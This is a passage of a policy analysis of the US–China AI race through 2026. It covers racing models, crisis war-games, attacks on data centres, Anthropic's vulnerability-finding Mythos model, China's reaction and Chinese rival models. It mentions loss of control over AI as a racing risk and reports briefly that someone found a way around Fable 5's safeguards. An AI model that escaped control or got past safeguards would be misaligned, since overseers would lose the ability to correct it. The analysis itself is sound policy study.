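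Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. If superintelligence is as decisive as advocates of racing believe, then racing could provoke a great-power war or end in loss of control over the AI. Each country should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and the remaining problem is whether it trusts the other to hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the answer depends on what leaders think is at stake. It scores a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe as −C. Pausing is safe, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of the calculation, two evenly matched countries each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and a country that races while the other pauses has a 90 per cent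 chance if it avoids catastrophe. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, against 0.5 for pausing. Pausing is then better only if leaders think a catastrophe would be at least 1.8 times as bad as victory would be good. If defeat is only half as bad (W = 0.5), this threshold falls to about 0.4.

Leaders who believe in decisive advantage are therefore the hardest to persuade to pause, and a pause would be easier if superintelligence arrived gradually, as Mazarr describes. But Roussel and colleagues also found that the temptation to race is greatest when the two countries are almost level. This conflicts with Mazarr's hope that countries will feel safe by keeping up with each other. The result depends heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence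 until it is demonstrably safe.

All these models predict what leaders would do if they had certain beliefs and preferences. They aren't evidence of whether Trump or Xi has them.

### What players did in crisis exercises

RAND has also run a series of exercises in which people play senior American officials in an imagined AI crisis. Writing for RAND, Rich Girven described them as a way to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative.

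*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players, led by a simulated national security adviser, first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company told them that its system had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support. The players had to recommend to the president how to respond.

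The players' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed it would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would move too fast for the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but could make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. They all faced the same scenario, so the exercise supports Mueller's point that beliefs about AGI may matter more than the technology itself.

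Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, Intelligence Rising, in which teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies. Its developers found that when teams playing governments thought they were falling behind, they sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers had become more concerned about this over time.

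Such games are good at revealing options and arguments that planners have overlooked, but poor at estimating how likely anything is. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, lists some reasons: organisers usually run a game only a few times, they cannot control for the players' backgrounds, and players are much keener to act than real leaders are. Two Moonshots was run six times, so even if players had chosen the same response every time, the true rate of that response could plausibly be as low as 60 per cent. Players also know that nobody will die. And since the players in Two Moonshots took American roles, their choices are no guide to how the Politburo would react to an American breakthrough.

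### Speed, secrecy and military AI

Most of these arguments assume that governments will be unsure how close their rivals are to AGI. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. She compares it to the early Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress happens in private code and data. She therefore thinks a faster race could be safer than a slow one, provided that governments can follow each other's test results and use of computing power. AGI might even help them forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

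Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. Competing companies already cut corners. Two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

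Kreps allowed 15 to 30 years for full AGI to arrive, while Brundage expected AI to do almost any valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which she admits is hard to sustain because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers she and Brundage describe.

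In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a conventional arms-control treaty would not solve the problem. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. This could reduce false alarms about weapons, but it would do less to ease the fear behind MAIM, because a general-purpose model has no military label during training.

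### Can the leading country reassure its rival?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what America could do if its rivals came to believe it was about to gain overwhelming power. They suggest that America try to convince these rivals that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. They say this would be in America's own interest, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging.

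Promises are easy to make, so America would have to back its own with other measures. It could make commitments publicly, so that breaking them would damage its reputation. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI models follow, or change who in government may use the most powerful systems and how. The strongest measures would make an attack that threatened a rival's survival difficult or impossible, whatever a future president wanted, but some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

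Patell and Guest acknowledge several obstacles. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Presidents leave office, and even one who stays may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. If China were certain that America would gain decisive power and that it wanted to use it, these measures would probably not be enough.

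But China is unlikely to be certain, which makes modest reassurance more useful. In the earlier example, striking becomes the better choice once leaders put the chance of a shift in power above 25 per cent. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 70 per cent chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 70 per cent chance that America would be that country, and a 60 per cent chance that it would use the power against China. Multiplied together, these give about 29 per cent, which is above the threshold. If America's conduct lowered only the last figure, to 50 per cent, the total would fall to 24.5 per cent and waiting would be better.

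American policy in 2025 sent the opposite signal. Trump's AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and Chinese readers were unlikely to think this meant only market share. American companies can cause alarm too. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power, so a White House promise might not calm fears about what a private laboratory was building.

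### Chips and Taiwan

Chip controls may also tempt China to blockade Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies can buy some of the advanced chips made in Taiwan, a war that wrecked the island's factories would hurt both China and America. If Washington cut China off entirely, China would have less to lose from such a war, while American developers would have as much to lose as before. A Chinese leader frightened of American superintelligence might then see a blockade as a way to slow its development without bombing American data centres.

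This argument about incentives makes sense, but it has limits. A blockade would not take away the large stock of chips that American companies already own, and it could start the war with America that China would be hoping to avoid. Chinese chipmakers expect to increase their output greatly within a year or two, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. Trump's decision to sell H200s also weakened the incentive for the time being by giving China more to lose. Chinese leaders wanted control of Taiwan long before AI chips mattered, so fear of falling behind would at most add to their existing motives.

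Delaney notes that Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. A war that began over the island's political status could also lead to the attacks that MAIM predicts would result from a race to superintelligence.

### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Iran's Shahed-136 drones cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each, and its ballistic missiles $1 million to $2 million, far less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Analysts thought Iran had thousands of drones, perhaps as many as 80,000, which it could send in large numbers to overwhelm air defences. A country could buy at least 20,000 Shahed-136 drones for the price of $1 billion worth of computing hardware.

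The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are physically vulnerable, and Brookings' view that American sites overseas are natural targets. But they are not evidence that fear of superintelligence leads to attacks. Iran was not competing to build frontier models, and a commercial data centre in the Gulf is a valuable American asset for much the same reasons as an oil terminal or a port.

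China would find it far harder to attack the largest American data centres, which are on the other side of the Pacific in a country with nuclear weapons. It would need agents on the ground, hackers or long-range missiles, and American commanders might mistake an incoming missile for a nuclear one. But one reason Delaney had given for doubting that China would attack was that there was no precedent for striking a rival's civilian AI projects. That reason was somewhat weaker after March 2026, because a government had shown that it would treat commercial data centres as targets in war.

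## April to August 2026: Beijing responds to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, a few weeks after Iran's attacks in the Gulf, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to a few dozen selected organisations, most of them American and none Chinese. Mythos gave China a more direct reason to worry about AI than the attacks had. It was also the first serious test of the argument, made by Chinese experts such as Di Dongsheng, that China lost little by being some months behind.

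### A model that only one side could use

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and reasoning. In a few weeks it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

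The launch partners in Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They were all supposed to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

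Anthropic also wrote that these abilities were another reason America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

### Why a short lag could matter more in hacking

A lag of months does little harm if AI is used mainly in factories and hospitals. It matters more in hacking, because the side that has the better model first can use those months to change both sides' positions.

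A country whose models lag temporarily could remain at a disadvantage after it catches up. In a hypothetical case, two countries each have 1,000 undiscovered flaws in software that only they use. One country gets a model that can find 100 flaws a month in its own software and 100 in its rival's. The rival gets an equally good model eight months later. By then, the first country could have fixed 800 of its own flaws and made a secret list of 800 in the rival's software. The rival's model would have only 200 flaws left to find in the first country's software, and the rival would need at least another eight months to find and fix the 800 on the secret list.

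The example assumes that developers can fix flaws as fast as a model finds them, which was not generally true. Anthropic said in its May update that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch what AI had found. If the first country can fix only 30 flaws a month, 760 remain unfixed after eight months, and its defences are not much better than before. But it still has its list of 800 flaws in the rival's software. Slow patching therefore reduces the first country's advantage in defence much more than its advantage in attack.

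Anthropic offered Mythos to its Project Glasswing partners for defence, but Chinese officials had reasons not to find this very reassuring. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May that the National Security Agency, which runs much of America's electronic espionage, was already testing Mythos. It also reported that the United States and China were both testing what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. The previous November, Anthropic had accused Beijing of using an earlier Claude model to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

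### April: what the technology press and security industry made of it

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, found that the technology press mostly believed Anthropic and regarded it with "slightly-grudging esteem". This was surprising because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a leading supporter of chip controls, and some Chinese people called Claude "anti-China AI". Chinese programmers still liked the company's coding tools, although Claude was not officially available in China. One columnist for the technology site GeekPark defended the decision to withhold Mythos, arguing that Anthropic had to disclose the danger to get people to act on it, but that releasing the model could set off a catastrophe.

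Founder Park, a sister publication for entrepreneurs, was much gloomier. It argued that the whole industry assumes companies will sell their best models to anyone who pays, and that this might soon stop being true. A company with a model like Mythos could earn more by protecting approved customers, and "collecting protection money makes money too". The article mentioned China only in passing, but it said the belief that other companies would soon catch up was based on the experience of the past year. It argued that if the leading companies stopped selling their best models, those behind could no longer distil them and would find it increasingly hard to learn how they worked.

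This challenged Chinese strategy more seriously than the flaws in OpenBSD did, because following is easy only while the follower can see what the leader is doing. Another popular commentator, Cyber Zen Heart, thought the limited release reflected both real concern about safety and a wish to control prices and access. By the commentator's figures, Glasswing's members would pay about 67 per cent more for Mythos than for Anthropic's previous best model once their free credits ran out. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. A company with those motives would probably want to sell the model widely as soon as it safely could.

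An anonymous security researcher told the consumer technology outlet X.PIN that if Anthropic's technical report was true, half of the people working in internet security "should just jump into a river". The researcher was deliberately exaggerating, and added that the published flaws would not yet let anybody empty a user's Alipay account. But the researcher worried that attacks would no longer need experts, and so thought it sensible to let big companies test their own systems first.

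Analysts in China at the market research firm IDC came closest to describing a strategic problem. They wrote that Glasswing's members could improve their defences quickly and share what they learned, while Chinese security companies had to rely on their own efforts. They expected this "generational gap" in finding zero-day flaws to widen and to be hard to close in the short term. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices used much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. The analysts thought these organisations would stay exposed for longer, at a time when attacks by foreign states were becoming harder to detect.

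IDC's analysts overstated one part of the problem, because the maintainers of Linux and FFmpeg publish their fixes, and a Chinese bank can install them as soon as an American one can. But Glasswing's members could learn about some flaws before the fixes were public, and nobody was using Mythos to check Chinese banking software or messaging apps for their makers. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which increases the risk to organisations that are slow to install it. The analysts had some reason to stress the danger, since IDC's clients include companies that sell security products, but they correctly described who had access.

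### May: a cautious ministry and a confident government

Chinese diplomats said very little about Mythos. On 7 May, a week before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments might start official talks on AI. The spokesman replied that there was "no information available at this time", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. He was far more forthcoming about Taiwan, which he called "the very core of China's core interests", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*.

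The two governments had held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, suggested that Mythos might have revived the idea of official talks. In the unofficial talks, the Americans usually wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control, while the Chinese were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese experts feared that joint safety tests would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese models. Others doubted that an American promise would survive the next election or a hostile Congress.

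Some Chinese observers also thought that Washington proposes talks and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. Anyone who believed this would have taken Trump's interest in AI talks as a sign that America was worried about its lead.

In other respects Beijing had reason to feel secure. CSIS's *A Confident Beijing Welcomes President Trump* described how China responded to an extension of American export controls in September 2025 by imposing worldwide rules on products containing its rare earths. The United States accepted a one-year truce that October instead of escalating. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against many of Trump's tariffs. CSIS's analysts concluded that Chinese leaders believed they could successfully resist him.

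It was hard to tell what Chinese officials thought of Mythos itself. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast from the time of the summit, one speaker had heard contradictory accounts from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials reportedly played the model down as one more hacking tool in a field they already understood, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk about it. These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, but they suggest that officials in Beijing did not share a single opinion.

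AI was a main subject at a Trump–Xi summit for the first time. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported beforehand that two American officials familiar with the preparations thought substantial commitments were unlikely. The summit produced none, but the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the development and governance of AI, as PBS later reported. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the meeting was valuable because the two sides discussed "bottom lines" and kept the conversation going. They connected it to the leaders' new phrase for the relationship, "strategic stability".

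### What Americans said about their lead

On 14 May, during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, he said this was possible only because America was ahead. In the same interview, TechCentral reports, he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said that lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

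Bessent's explanation was the opposite of the Chinese observers' theory that Americans negotiate when their lead is small. He had an obvious reason to give it, since an American official in Beijing would not want voters to think he was negotiating from weakness. It is still a good example of the attitude Mazarr described, because Bessent presented America's lead as the basis for talks and showed no sign of expecting to lose it soon.

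Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published the evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted each field equally. The gap varied widely across benchmarks.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
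| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Work out abstract patterns | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek nearly matched the American models on the two widely used public tests at the bottom of the table, but did much worse on hacking. CAISI estimated its hacking score from a sample of the 285 puzzles, so that figure is less certain than the others. DeepSeek cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

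The eight-month figure left out Mythos because CAISI compared only publicly released models. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was substantially better at hacking than Opus 4.6, which beat DeepSeek on CAISI's puzzles, so China's lag in hacking was probably longer than eight months. Amodei told CNBC that Chinese models might be six to 12 months behind Mythos, and Eric Schmidt put the general gap at roughly six months, according to Geopolitechs. Those estimates did not suggest that China would lack a comparable model for long.

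### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on the day of Bessent's interview, gives a much more ambitious account of the American lead. It argues that America and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly. The company wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

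In its first scenario, Washington does all this. By 2028 American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes another advance as large as Mythos, China doesn't achieve something similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does too little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies and ministries adopt AI faster, cheap Chinese models spread abroad, and the balance of power shifts in China's favour even though its models are slightly worse.

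Anthropic based its optimism mostly on compute. It cited an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It expected this advantage to compound, because more compute allows more experiments and AI models were starting to help build their successors. It also cited the makers of the Firefox browser, who with Mythos's help had fixed more security flaws in April than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic also quoted a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" when the other side suddenly produced a Gatling gun.

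Anthropic would gain from nearly everything it recommended. It also picked the most striking Chinese quotation it could find, from an analyst it did not name. But in the paper's second scenario, Anthropic conceded that China could win by using slightly worse models more widely, as Di had argued, even though the company considers having the best model the most important part of the competition.

The first scenario carries a greater risk of conflict. Anthropic wrote that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and give Beijing an incentive to cooperate. That may be true once the advantage exists, but Fearon's commitment problem arises earlier, while the weaker side can still try to prevent it. In the invented hacking example, a ten-month lead is enough to find every flaw in the rival's software. A Chinese official who read the paper would learn that an influential American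 company wanted a lead at least that long, thought 2026 was the year to secure it, and expected it to keep growing. Anthropic also said it supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and hoped for peaceful relations, but it thought the talks would go best if America was far ahead.

### June: Washington withdraws the models from everyone

On 12 June the American government itself restricted Anthropic's newest models with an order under export control rules. The company had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company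 could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and an American official confirmed that it had come from the Commerce Department.

The letter did not explain the threat to national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if one narrow weakness was enough to force a recall. The government restored access on 1 July. In October the legal publication Lawfare reported that one analysis considered the result a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

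The order is poor evidence that American officials feared China was about to overtake them. It applied to British and Japanese customers as much as to Chinese ones, and it took America's best models off the market for 19 days. A government that feared losing its lead within weeks would have been reluctant to do that. American officials seem to have worried more about who might misuse the models, and they evidently thought they could tolerate the delay.

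Beijing could easily have seen the order differently. The American government had now applied the same kind of law to a piece of software as to advanced chips, which supported the view that such models were weapons. The order also showed that a private company could not guarantee foreigners continued access to its models, even if it wanted to.

### June and July: Chinese institutions start to prepare

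China's Foreign Ministry kept to general principles. When a state television reporter asked about a contest between China and the United States, spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that AI was a new frontier for all humanity and should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026).

Experts close to the government were more direct. The day before, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, had warned in an essay on the model, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), that the breakthrough, and the concentration of power in a few technology giants, could intensify geopolitical competition. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026) reports that on 16 June nearly 100 people from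 regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar, co-organised by Tsinghua University, on the danger Mythos posed to finance. The subject suggests that they were worried about protecting banks, a serious but fairly specific problem.

The strongest language came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a speech in Beijing on 24 June, he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. He thought the Americans had been "astute" to create Project Glasswing, and that it left China at a strategic disadvantage. American organisations could use the model to examine Chinese systems, he said, while the Chinese could not even get a glimpse of it.

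Zhou wanted China to build its own equivalent of Mythos. He hoped this would create a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" like that of nuclear-armed states, making each side afraid to attack the other. His proposal differs from MAIM, in which a state sabotages its rival's project before it succeeds, because he accepted that the Americans already had such a capability. Zhou runs a company that would expect to win contracts if the government agreed with him, so his speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade officials than of what they believed.

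By late June, Chinese security companies and leading state universities were already building AI agents and training specialists to defend against AI-assisted attacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). The training also covered offensive skills.

In July Xi Jinping called for more international cooperation on AI at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, and criticised American limits on sharing technology. By then the two governments were also arguing about distillation. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong new model, Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that stole American intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said that companies in both countries used distillation, according to Georgetown's CSET translation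 of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

### August: officials describe an offensive weapon

In early August, Bloomberg published the first detailed account of what Chinese officials thought in private, based on anonymous sources familiar with the matter. According to its opening, which OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces, officials worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos and other American frontier models and saw that such models could be used as offensive weapons. They also questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes.

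The second half of the report attracted less attention. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), which has the fullest version, says that Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic or any other American developer. Officials were drawing up possible responses in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, including sanctions and adding American companies to a list of restricted organisations. In the meantime, China wanted a warm atmosphere before Xi's September visit to America and a "win-win" approach to the AI talks expected before the visit.

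The Standard in Hong Kong and many other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on Bloomberg, so it counts as one report. Bloomberg's sources did not say which ministries were anxious or how senior the officials were. The sources may also have wanted to influence the negotiations that were about to start, since a story that China was alarmed and felt unfairly excluded might encourage the Americans to offer access or restraint.

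The countermeasures were mild. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* noted that Anthropic did no business in China, so sanctions on it would have little commercial effect. They would be a signal, like the export controls that China placed on two American rare-earth companies in June after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. China also planned to use the countermeasures only if America imposed sanctions. Officials who thought Mythos was about to give America decisive power would have had little reason to prepare a response only to a separate trade dispute.

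The White House did not sound worried in reply. Liz Huston, a spokeswoman, told Bloomberg that the administration was working to increase America's lead. Trump had sounded slightly less certain a few days earlier, when he said of possible new controls on AI that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden, we come in second to China".

In late August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, attacked Anthropic in a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes the account's complaint that American proposals for controlling AI would make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". This objection to rules that would fix China's position below America's is closer to a fear of lasting subordination than to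 a fear of hackers. But the post was a public attack before negotiations, so it may reflect China's bargaining position more than its fears.

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, confirmed part of Bloomberg's story on the record in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The first of the six major risks he listed was the use of AI to spread political rumours and undermine the Party's ideology.

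### Fear of hacking or fear of defeat?

The evidence points to a real but fairly narrow fear that American models could find weaknesses in Chinese computer systems faster than China could repair them. Chen, Zhou, the IDC analysts and Bloomberg's sources all shared this worry. Chen's article matters most because he runs the ministry responsible for much of China's espionage and put his name to the warning. None of them is reported as saying that America would soon be able to dictate terms to China, which is what an imminent strategic disadvantage would mean.

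A large enough advantage in hacking could conceivably lead there. A state that could switch off a rival's banks, power stations and military communications at will would have enormous leverage, and might make the rival doubt its nuclear forces would work. Chinese military planners may have considered this in secret. But Zhou mentioned nuclear weapons as a comparison, and public discussion was mostly about banks, infrastructure and access to the model.

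China's conduct also fits the narrower fear better. It trained specialists, held seminars, prepared sanctions in case it needed them, agreed to a dialogue and went ahead with plans for Xi's visit. None of these goes beyond the mildest step on the ladder of actions. China may also have spied more on Anthropic and its partners, or even sabotaged them, in ways outsiders could not see.

Mythos weakened the argument that a lag of months is harmless. Chinese experts now had to consider what the leader could do in hacking, and perhaps in other military uses, before the follower caught up. But they could also expect to catch up, because Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as good as Mythos within six to 12 months. If Chinese officials believed that, building their own version was a much safer way to end the disadvantage than attacking the people who had built Mythos.

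## June to early September 2026: strong Chinese models unsettle Washington

While Chinese officials were still working out what Mythos meant for them, two Chinese companies alarmed Washington. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Both open-weight models came surprisingly close to the best American ones. By early September, an analyst at a Washington think tank was publicly discussing what the government would need to know before bombing Chinese data centres. Some Americans now sounded like Fearon's declining state, although the government mostly talked about sanctions and bans.

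### GLM-5.2 and the hacking gap

GLM-5.2 appeared at an awkward moment, because the government's order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until 1 July. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported on 23 June that the Chinese model matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic work, long tasks that a model plans and carries out by itself. Security researchers said it could also match the latest American models at finding security bugs, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. It still lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in other tasks.

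For more than a week, American companies could download a Chinese model that was good at finding software bugs but could not buy Anthropic's newest model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting each other off. He also called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that America had the best models, since Chinese laboratories might have very good unreleased ones.

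The comparison with Mythos was less alarming than it sounded. Chinese models had matched it only in some scenarios. Finding a bug is just the first stage of an attack, and Mythos could combine several flaws into a working break-in. Axios also pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security company Aisle claimed to beat Mythos in several tests. If many systems could find these bugs, matching Mythos at finding them was weak evidence that China had caught up in hacking as a whole.

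David Sacks, who had by then left his job as Trump's AI adviser, said in June that America led China by only six to nine months. A year earlier he had put the lead at three to six months, so if he was measuring the same thing both times, he thought it had grown. Axios, however, presented his June estimate as a sign of how close China was.

### How good was Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 caused a bigger shock. In some tests it matched or beat Claude Fable 5, one of the most advanced American models, at a fraction of the cost, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In a later essay for a Beijing reading club, the Chinese writer Zhou Li described it as part of a collective breakthrough by three companies. The table gives his figures. A model's parameters are the numbers its developer adjusts in training.

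| Model | Total parameters | Active at any one time | Result that Zhou singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July) | 2.8 trillion | About 104 billion | First in a test of writing code for web pages, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (final version, August) | 1.6 trillion | About 49 billion | Close to the best closed models at repairing software |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu, August) | 743 billion | About 40 billion | 84.5 in a test of finding flaws in source code, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 |

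K3 uses less than 4 per cent of its parameters for each piece of text it processes, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. But the computer still has to hold all of them in memory, where they take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Anyone may download K3, but few organisations own enough chips to run it. Most customers would have to rent it from cloud companies, which Washington can pressure.

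The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of 1 or 2 per cent in a model's knowledge was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. That may well be true of customer service or routine programming, but it is less true of hacking or weapons research, where a small advantage can decide whether an attack works. Low prices also don't necessarily reflect efficiency. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) described a price war that threatened to wipe out Chinese AI companies' profits, so some may have been selling very cheaply to win customers.

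K3 also trailed the American frontier overall, as Moonshot admitted in its technical report. In July, K3 ranked third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News. Zhou puts it fourth out of 189 models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models.

For a few days in July, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. In 2022, some experts had put it at three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). But any estimate made just after a Chinese release will be unusually low, because the gap shrinks when the follower releases a model and then grows until the next one. The talk of weeks arose because K3 came out about five weeks after Fable 5. But K3 also came out more than three months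 after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which most people could not use, so officials who knew about the restricted models had less reason to panic than those who went by the public rankings.

### What distillation and chips explain

Anthropic and OpenAI explained the strength of Chinese models by accusing Chinese laboratories of using distillation to copy advanced reasoning from the two companies' models. The White House had said in April that distillation was happening on an "industrial scale".

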